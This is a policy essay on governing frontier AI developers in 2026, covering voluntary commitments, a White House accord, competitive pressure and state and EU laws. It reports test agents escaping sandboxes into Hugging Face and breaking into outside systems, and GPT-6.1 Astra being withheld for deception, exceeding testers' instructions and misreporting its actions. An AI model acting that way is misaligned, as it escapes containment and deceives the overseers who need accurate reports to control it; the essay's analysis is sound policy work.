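OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach that level.

Despite that rating, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra the same month, with stronger protection against customers who might use it for attacks and closer monitoring of the model's own behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards for each stage of a model's life. During research, the company isolates the model in sandboxes. Once employees start using it, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and monitors it closely. Customers get a version with further measures that block misuse.

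OpenAI's protections failed at the research stage in July, when agents got out of their sandboxes and into Hugging Face. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) put the overhead of better monitoring at that stage at about 20% of computing power, which a company could otherwise use for research or customers.

Constantin also reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as Astra approached the Critical level. The old text needed revision because experts could not agree on whether earlier models had already reached that level. But a company that can change its rules as a model approaches a threshold can also make them easier to comply with. OpenAI later declared that Astra had reached the Critical level, which is some evidence that the rewrite was not an attempt to avoid the consequences.

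### How companies scored on the 2023 pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check of those commitments. The team turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They initially agreed on 76% of the answers and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments' vague wording.

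The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Meta and Amazon both scored 67% and Nvidia 50%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies did worst on securing model weights, where they averaged 17%. Eleven, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three criteria, and none met all three. Only Anthropic had described a programme for detecting insider threats, which is the main protection against an employee selling a model.

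In contrast, all 16 companies had reported what their models could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since advertising a model's abilities helps a company attract customers.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, though it may have done so privately. Only one of the eight commitments asked for public reporting, and a company that described its security in full would help thieves. Still, for each of the three questions about model weights, at least one company published enough to satisfy the researchers, so the others could probably have said more. Some zeros also matter less because several signatories hardly develop their own models.

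The scoring was generous in other ways. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour conflicted with them. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they made no models that produce either.

It is also unclear how much the pledges changed companies' behavior. The first seven signatories scored 69% on average and the eight that joined in September scored 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the high scores reflect what those companies would have done without the pledges.

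### xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers

That study does not cover xAI or any Chinese developer because none of them signed the 2023 commitments. SaferAI's comparison of published frameworks includes xAI and Meta, but a company can raise its score just by writing a better document.

A company's later actions are more informative than its promises. xAI did not publish the usual evaluation report for Grok 4, despite its promise, and Meta said very little about its own model's break-in.

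Among Chinese developers, Z.ai made the Seoul promise, while Moonshot is not on METR's list of companies that did. Both still took some care with their recent open models. Z.ai briefly delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, and Moonshot filtered the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai was not obviously more careful than Moonshot, though two companies are too few to support a general rule.

### The accord of September 2026

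After the break-ins of July 2026, the US government again turned to voluntary promises. In early August the White House agreed on a new framework with the leading developers but did not publish it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. Outsiders cannot judge whether a company has kept to a framework they have not seen.

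On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed a public document called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. The document is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

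According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should also ensure that models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways".
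2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The wording about hacking closely fits the summer's careless tests, but it does little about the other two ways a developer could enable an attack. It covers only unintended hacking, so it would not apply to a company that attacked someone on purpose, and none of the four layers limits who may download a model's weights.

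The board committee could be a real change. SaferAI found a board-level risk committee at only three of the twelve companies it studied in 2025. All six signatories were among the twelve, so at least three of them had no such committee at the time and would have had to create one, unless they had done so since the study.

Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed. Not signing is weak evidence about their safety, because both had scored at least as well as Meta on the 2023 pledges, and Nvidia had scored lower than all three. In *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Stan (2026) relays press reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote the first draft and sent it round before the lunch. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. The companies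 therefore largely set their own terms.

There are no penalties for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, was firmer in October, when it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). This warning may have some effect even without a fine, because a government can put pressure on companies in many other ways. It is unclear whether this government would do so to its allies in the industry. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data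 centre expansion*, 2026).

The accord originally had no timetable either. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on dates for what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still describes as a nonbinding accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
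|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Put some of its own staff in charge of watching over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying |

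Most of these are easy for outsiders to check, which is a clear improvement on 2023. For example, they can tell whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. But the audits themselves have no deadline, so companies can meet every deadline before an auditor has examined anything. The auditors will also start work up to a month before the minimum standards are due. Each company writes its own standards, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company meets a standard that is too low.

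Wang and colleagues had recommended that future pledges be specific, suit the companies that make them and let the public verify the results. The December dates partly meet the call for specificity. The accord is weakest on public verification, since the auditors report to the company's own board. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is more favourable. Londono regards the accord as in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open.

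### Why competition erodes restraint

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model has a 5% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and that three more months of work on safeguards would remove that risk. On average, waiting would prevent $500 million of damage. But most of the victims would be strangers to the company, and it expects to pay for only a fifth of any damage, so waiting would save it just $100 million on average.

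If its rivals keep selling, the company might lose $300 million of business during the delay, so it releases the model. If they all agree to wait, customers can't switch to a rival, and the delay might cost each company only $50 million, which would make waiting worthwhile. However, any company that broke the agreement could take the others' customers, so each needs a way to check that the rest are waiting.

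Real companies don't have such neat figures, which probably makes things worse. A manager who delays a model will see the lost sales within weeks but never see the damage the delay prevented, and so will find it easy to believe that the model is safe enough to release.

OpenAI has shown signs of this pressure. Duball cites a New York Times report that staff raised concerns about the security of the company's models months before the Hugging Face breach, and that nobody acted on them. In emails seen by the newspaper, executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. A company with no rivals would have had much less need to rush, though the emails do not prove that competition was the reason.

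Competition also makes one company's caution less useful. An OpenAI model matched Mythos Preview within weeks of Anthropic's decision to withhold it. A company could reasonably ask why it should give up sales if the public will face the same risk a few weeks later. Even a short delay helps defenders, which weakens this argument, but every developer can use it, including the one whose release would prompt others to release theirs.

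Duball reports that Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in "race dynamics" can reduce the risks. In the example, liability would make the company expect to pay for a larger share of the damage, and an agreed pace would reduce what it loses by waiting.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies sometimes hold back a product they could sell. On 28 September 2026, the day before the White House accord, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what testers had asked it to do without asking for further directions.

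Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within what it was permitted to do, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. A model that can hack and exceeds its instructions may enter systems it isn't authorized to access, and if it also misreports its actions, the intrusion is harder to find.

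Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was a real but limited setback for OpenAI. The company had planned to launch the model in October, and Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. But GPT-6 Astra had come out only weeks earlier, so OpenAI still had a leading product to sell, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

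Good behaviour was also in OpenAI's commercial interest here, because businesses do not want to give an AI agent access to their files if it ignores its limits and hides what it has done. So the case does not show whether OpenAI would withhold a model that served customers well but was too useful to attackers. GPT-6 Astra, which reached the Critical level, was closer to such a model, and OpenAI released it with extra safeguards.

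The case is still good evidence that safety tests can change what a company does, but it is less clear that a published commitment caused the change. The Wall Street Journal broke the news before OpenAI confirmed it, and Jain referred to a general safety bar, not a threshold in the framework. OpenAI may simply have become more careful after the summer. If so, that caution could fade as people forget the Hugging Face breach, unless the company writes it into rules that outsiders can check.

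### Why a company might keep a costly promise

The fear of losing customers, which discourages deliberate attacks, also gives companies a reason to keep their safety commitments. Companies that break them may also lose employees, because some of the people who build these models care a great deal about safety and can easily find work elsewhere.

Investors now also have a direct interest in whether companies keep their commitments. Duball cites a warning in Anthropic's stock market prospectus that the company could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A broken public promise would be useful evidence for such a claim. Some state laws also require developers to follow their own frameworks, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague.

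As with deliberate attacks, these reasons carry less weight with a company that is small, failing or state-backed. They carry more weight when a promise is specific enough for people to notice if the company breaks it. The 2023 signatories promised to "empower" their safety teams, and it is hard to catch a company failing to do that, but it would be obvious if a company had no auditor on 1 January.

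OpenAI has proposed a more demanding commitment that would apply during training instead of only before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case like those used in aviation or nuclear power, a detailed argument backed by evidence that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI admits that safety cases this rigorous are still an aspiration.

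### Proposals for an agreed pace

If competition makes it hard for companies to hold back, they could agree to slow down together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been the most vocal supporter of pacing the development of frontier models, according to Duball. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 55% of American respondents thought it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. A public campaign called Team Human demands an international agreement to slow AI down, Hiscott and Hendrycks report.

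OpenAI has moved in the same direction. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described how the company was using new safeguards to guide the speed of its own work. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* then called for collective action by the leading developers, together with government measures that change incentives and help companies monitor one another. Government involvement would also help with a legal problem, since competition law generally disfavors agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

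OpenAI made a more concrete proposal at the end of November. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post, explains that developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground to competitors, and said that its own pause in training and evaluating its most capable models had weakened its competitive position.

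The proposal leaves open where the first limit would be and what a developer would have to do to move past it. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as one measure of progress. Perplexity is a single number that developers can track as their models improve, but by itself it would be a poor guide to hacking ability, partly because it does not measure the software around a model, which heavily affects how well the model performs as an agent. OpenAI also proposes using other tests, and assessments of cybersecurity risk would have to rely mostly on those.

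An agreement would also have to cover models that companies use only internally. If developers delayed releases but kept training at full speed, attackers would wait longer for new models, but the most capable ones would still run inside companies whose tests have repeatedly leaked onto the internet. Checking that a rival has slowed its training would require access to its computers or records, which companies guard closely.

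Competition from Chinese developers is the hardest problem for a pause by American companies. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, matched a closed American model from June, a gap of five months. If American companies paused for much longer than that, Chinese developers might overtake them and would then decide how to release the most capable models. The gap might close more slowly, because some Chinese progress may come from training on the answers of American models, which would stop improving during a pause. But a long slowdown would probably need China's agreement. In early October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had ruled out such cooperation, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping the week before.

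## Should the law single out developers without a safety culture?

Voluntary commitments bind only the companies that make them. A law could bind the others, and there is a simple case for aiming it at the least careful developer. Attackers will use whichever capable model is easiest to misuse, so the developer with the weakest safeguards largely determines what they can do. Because safeguards take time and money, that developer may also take customers from its more careful rivals, which tempts them to weaken their own safeguards. Forcing it to take the same precautions would remove much of the danger and cost the careful companies very little, since they already pay for safeguards.

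Just Security argued along these lines after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. Anthropic's chief executive made a similar point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), writing that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developers put in place.

The least careful developer sets the risk for everyone in the case of permissive release, because attackers can choose among the available models. This is less true of careless testing, since each developer's tests add risk whatever its rivals do.

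### An invented example

Suppose six companies develop frontier models. Five are careful, and each has a 2% chance of causing a major incident over some period. The sixth is careless and has a 50% chance. Suppose also that the incidents are independent, so an incident at one company doesn't change the chance of one at another.

The five careful companies each have a 98% chance of avoiding a major incident, and the sixth has a 50% chance. The chance that all six avoid one is 0.98⁵ × 0.5, or about 45%, so the chance of at least one major incident is about 55%. The table also shows how this total changes if the five careful companies are less safe than they seem.

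| Risk at each of the five careful companies | Total risk with the careless company | Total risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 55% | 10% |
| 10% | 70% | 41% |

Removing the careless company reduces the risk more than any other change in both rows, because that company alone would pose a 50% risk even if the other five became perfectly safe. The risk that remains, and so whether a law aimed only at that company is enough, depends entirely on how safe the other five are. If each of them poses a 2% risk, such a law nearly solves the problem. If each poses a 10% risk, there is still a two-in-five chance of a major incident, and the other five need rules as well.

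A law would more likely reform the careless company than close it. If all six companies ended up at a 2% risk, the total risk would be about 11%, almost as low as if the careless one had closed.

The result also depends on the assumption that the companies' risks are independent. Attackers who can no longer use the careless company's model may turn to the others. If that raised the risk at each of the other five from 2% to 5%, their combined risk would be about 23% instead of 10%. A mistake by a shared supplier could also cause incidents at several developers at once. Irregular, for example, ran the tests behind several of the break-ins of 2026.

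### How safe are the careful companies?

Nobody knows the real percentages. The models that broke into other organisations' systems during tests came from companies with published safety frameworks. Those incidents were far from large-scale, so they don't show that a major one is likely, but they suggest that the risk at such companies isn't negligible.

In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter rules, accuses all three leading developers of retreating from their safety commitments, or finding ways round them, in the past two years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers Anthropic's safety culture "relatively strong" but still inadequate.

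This is a good reason not to exempt companies with a good reputation. Another is that a regulator can't tell which developers are careless without examining all of them. If the careful ones are as careful as they say, most of the rules should add little to their work.

### Company, model, use or harm

A law also needs a trigger that determines who must comply. Legislators can base it on the company, the model, how people use the model, or the harm it causes.

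In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for regulating the company. Their sample law would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. It would apply to what the company does as a whole, including how it trains, tests and guards its models.

Some writers compare AI developers to banks rather than drug makers. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, so the law can approve it as a product. A failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky, so the law supervises the bank. Some of the worst failures at an AI company would likewise have little to do with any one model. The company might fail to vet employees who could sabotage its systems, let a foreign government steal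 a secret training method, or quietly abolish an internal safety check.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion. They reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that with so few frontier developers the split would be obvious. The second is that dangerous abilities will spread to companies well behind the frontier, and they admit they have no very good solution to this. The second objection has become more pressing since they wrote in July 2025, because an open-weight model has now matched Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests.

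Their trigger also selects developers by size, so it covers a careful company that spends $2 billion but not a reckless one that spends $200 million.

Regulations on AI models usually cover those trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, explains that this approach is appealing because training compute is fairly easy to measure, it tracks ability within a given type of model, and a high threshold spares small developers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, used a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the threshold but beat many frontier models at programming. Caputo (2025) warns that such changes in how companies build models have serious consequences for rules that depend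 on training compute.

Developers also make many near-copies of a model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that checking each one may be impractical, so policymakers may prefer to regulate developers or families of models. A threshold based directly on dangerous abilities would avoid some of these problems, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

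Rules on how AI is used appeal to investors such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm's *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* objects that many proposals regulate AI's development instead. But rules on use add little against cyberattacks, because breaking into computers is already a crime, and people willing to commit it will ignore a rule about how they may use a model. In the Hugging Face breach, there was no user to regulate because OpenAI was still testing the models.

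Rules on how AI is used can also burden far more people. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans from businesses using AI in decisions such as hiring. The bill was worded so broadly that a company might have needed a plan just to advertise a job on social media.

Liability, which makes a company pay for harm it causes, comes closest to singling out careless developers. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes letting developers choose to be certified by a private body under government supervision. In return, nobody could sue them over customers' misuse of their models. According to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a discussion of the proposal, a developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

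Liability mostly takes effect after the damage is done, and only if the victim can identify the company and the company can pay. A small developer can go bankrupt when faced with a billion-dollar lawsuit, so it has less to lose than a large one. A liability shield could also weaken developers' incentive to do more than the certifier requires. ARI opposes giving companies immunity for complying with federal rules, and so does Anthropic (2026) in its proposal for a federal law.

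Rules against careless testing and poor protection of weights are best aimed at the company, because the same staff and procedures handle all of its models. Rules on permissive release also need to consider the model, since publishing the weights of a weak model does little harm. Anthropic's proposal considers both the company and the model, covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research.

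### Can a regulator inspect a culture?

A law can require some of the conditions that help employees act on their safety concerns, though it can't make managers care about safety. Anthropic's proposal would require developers to name an officer responsible for their safety framework and give staff an anonymous way to report problems. It would also forbid retaliation against staff. Under the Frontier Act, a bill in the US House, licensed outsiders would assess a developer's "governance policies and practices" (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The Frontier Act*, 2026).

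Nuclear power has some of the most intensive oversight of any industry. Ball and Ramakrishnan list licences for each site, continuous inspections, security clearances and formal training for operators. Yet the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has not made a good safety culture a binding requirement in itself. It set out what it expects of licensees in a 2011 policy statement, while its enforceable rules cover more concrete matters.

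In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that a body modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) should be able to block unsafe models. But the FAA had approved the Boeing 737 MAX before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. It had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the aircraft's flight-control software. The case shows how much a licence depends on honest information from the company, though it doesn't prove that licensing fails, since commercial flying remains very safe under the FAA. AI regulators would depend on developers at least as heavily.

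Financial regulators examine firms continually. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a similar system for AI, based on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Examiners would audit how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release, and would also test models that a company uses only internally. Employees who sign off on safety tests might need a personal licence. Engineers who could lose their licence would have a reason to refuse to approve a rushed test, and they could take the licence to another employer.

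Such inspections need penalties to be effective. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticises Amodei for comparing METR's independent monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. Karpf argues that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

The other danger is that developers could meet the law's requirements on paper without becoming safer. Amodei concedes that rules written too early can create "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" while missing the main risks. Thomas expects an industry body to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop, unless the government can impose its own. At a Senate hearing in late July, Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University said that no other field answers massive safety concerns with paperwork, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s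 Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*.

Requiring developers to justify their own precautions could limit box-ticking. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that regulators find it much easier to judge whether a company's precautions are adequate than to specify the right ones in advance. A developer could submit a safety case, as OpenAI has proposed for training runs, and an examiner could look for weak points. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that a regulator could later use the document to judge whether the developer had been negligent. A well-written safety case can still hide a poor culture, so examiners would need to compare it with logs, incident records and what employees tell them in private.

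Measuring a company's culture from outside is much less reliable. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that relying on published evidence let companies control their own scores. If a low score brought stricter regulation, companies would have even more reason to polish their documents.

Outside auditors may not be independent either. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) criticises proposals for licensed private verifiers and calls their independence an illusion. Anthropic's proposal acknowledges the risk of "evaluator shopping", in which a developer hires the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers. Pooled funding would also help, because evaluators could give harsh verdicts without losing income.

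Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, argues that rules on frontier AI are fundamentally harder to enforce than rules on earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses, because compliance is harder to verify. This objection applies more to a worldwide system than to domestic inspections, because a government can demand records from a company within its borders, although its inspectors still can't examine a secret training run they don't know about.

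### Would the rules serve the biggest companies?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of its regulators. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson, compares AI with the airlines. It argues that the airlines captured the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major carrier in 40 years. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reports a similar warning from Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir and has invested in Anthropic. Lonsdale said the safety rules that Anthropic and OpenAI want could create an oligopoly. His warning is somewhat more credible because, as an Anthropic investor, he might profit from that oligopoly.

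Some critics want strong regulation but don't want AI companies to design it. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) rejects both President Trump's view that no regulation is needed and the idea of leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a similar argument and points out that Anthropic was winning the race that its CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted to slow. *Right problem, wrong solution* (Browne, 2026) reports Silicon Valley critics' complaint that Amodei's principles happen to match Anthropic's commercial interests.

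Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that many people with nothing to gain share these fears. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Company leaders also voiced these fears before they had companies to protect. Amodei was discussing the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed.

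This is a good answer to the charge that the fears are invented, but it doesn't show whether the rules would be fair. A sincere executive can still propose a rule that suits the company. Also, most of Alexander's evidence concerns threats to humanity's survival rather than hacking.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws, found that US states had passed modest laws that mirror what the industry already does, while stricter bills failed. Supporters of targeting careless developers might welcome this, because such laws mainly burden the companies that lag behind. Critics can say, for the same reason, that the laws require almost no change from the leading companies.

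Good design can reduce the risk of capture. A safety regulator could let any company compete if its models met the same standard, unlike the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled which airlines could enter the market. Thomas would give independent members a majority on the governing board and have companies elect the industry's representatives, so that no firm has a guaranteed seat. The government would decide which companies the rules cover, because incumbents would want to set the scope to their own advantage.

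A government can also abuse the power to single out companies. Officials might call a developer careless because they dislike its politics. Anthropic, which has been in open conflict with the Trump administration, has an obvious interest in preventing this, but the protections it proposes would be worth having whichever company asked for them. Its proposal would require the same standards for all models of similar ability and let companies challenge decisions quickly in court.

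### Start-ups and open developers

A large developer can hire a department to deal with regulators, while a start-up may have to take engineers off its product to do the same work. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, warns that badly chosen thresholds could concentrate the market in a few powerful companies. Exempting companies with low revenue may not be enough, since Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, reports that start-ups dispute that such exemptions spare them the burden.

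Exemptions also conflict with the aim of reaching the least careful developer, which may well be small. Under Anthropic's proposal, a company with $400 million in AI revenue and $900 million in research spending would be exempt, however dangerous its model. Thomas would include start-ups that train models with at least 10²⁶ calculations, arguing that anyone who can afford that much computing power can afford to comply. This argument is more convincing for the few start-ups that train a frontier model from scratch than for the many that adapt someone else's.

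A law that required developers of open-weight models to monitor users or switch off downloaded copies would in effect ban open release. Critics of SB 1047 raised this objection to its "kill switch" requirement. Just Security proposes letting regulators delay a release if testing shows an unacceptable risk of severe harm. Most open models would still reach the public as before, but regulators would hold back a dangerous one while software makers fixed the flaws it could find. Thomas also suggests testing open-weight models at public expense, which would help developers that earn little from them.

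### Stricter rules for companies that fail inspections

A law could apply the same basic duties to every developer of dangerous models and add stricter ones when a company performs badly. In Thomas's system, a borderline model would need extra tests, and a repeat offender would face closer monitoring. For major violations, the government could impose large fines or suspend a model already in use. Anthropic's proposal includes fines that grow with a company's revenue and with repeated offences, and a possible ban on releasing further covered models until the company corrects its violations.

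This would single out careless companies for their conduct rather than their reputation or size, and it would also put pressure on a respected developer whose standards had slipped. But the penalties must not fall mainly on companies that report their own mistakes. Anthropic found its break-ins by searching its records, and a rule that counted each disclosed incident as an offence would have punished it for that search. Regulators could avoid this by treating prompt disclosure leniently and reserving the harshest penalties for concealment, false statements and known problems left unfixed.

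## What can governments already require of a careless developer?

American law does not yet impose stricter rules on developers that do badly on safety. Three states have passed laws on frontier AI, but as of early December 2026 only California's SB 53 was in force. The EU's AI Act covers more companies and allows larger fines. Computer-crime law applies to everyone, but legislators wrote it with human intruders in mind.

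To see the gaps, suppose a Californian developer called Fernhill earns $80 million a year. It trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the model is about as good at hacking as the best closed models. Fernhill then publishes the weights without letting any outsider test the model first.

| Law | Who it covers | Who enforces it | Highest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
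| New York RAISE Act | The same | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | The same | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Auditors who want the state's approval | Government Operations Agency | Loss of approval | 1 January 2027, with criteria due by 2028 |
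| California AB 1405 | Anyone who sells certain AI audits | Government Operations Agency | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General | Registration from 1 January 2029 |
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, with no revenue test | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

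### What the state laws ask for

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe how the company tests for dangerous abilities and how it decides whether its safeguards are adequate before it releases a model or uses it heavily in-house. It must also explain how the company protects unreleased model weights from thieves and from its own staff. The company must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It must also send the state a summary of the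 risks from internal use, normally every three months.

The company largely decides what its framework commits it to. It sets its own danger thresholds, and the law lets it release a model that crosses them unless its framework forbids that. The law firm CMS's analysis, *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, makes the same point and calls the maximum fine "hardly a major disincentive". That fine, $1 million, is 0.2% of a year's revenue even for a company that only just qualifies as large.

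New York's RAISE Act was originally tougher. The governor signed it in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation now costs at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million.

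As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still goes further than SB 53 in some ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also tell the state who owns them and contribute to the cost of supervision. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements by regulation. This may be the most useful difference, because the office can respond to changes in the technology without waiting for the legislature.

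In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to act and the first to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of compliance have real power.

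That last requirement is the closest any of these laws comes to an inspection of safety culture. But the auditor mainly checks whether the company has complied with the law, which largely means following a framework the company wrote itself. Good auditors may also be scarce. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may have no experience of formal audits.

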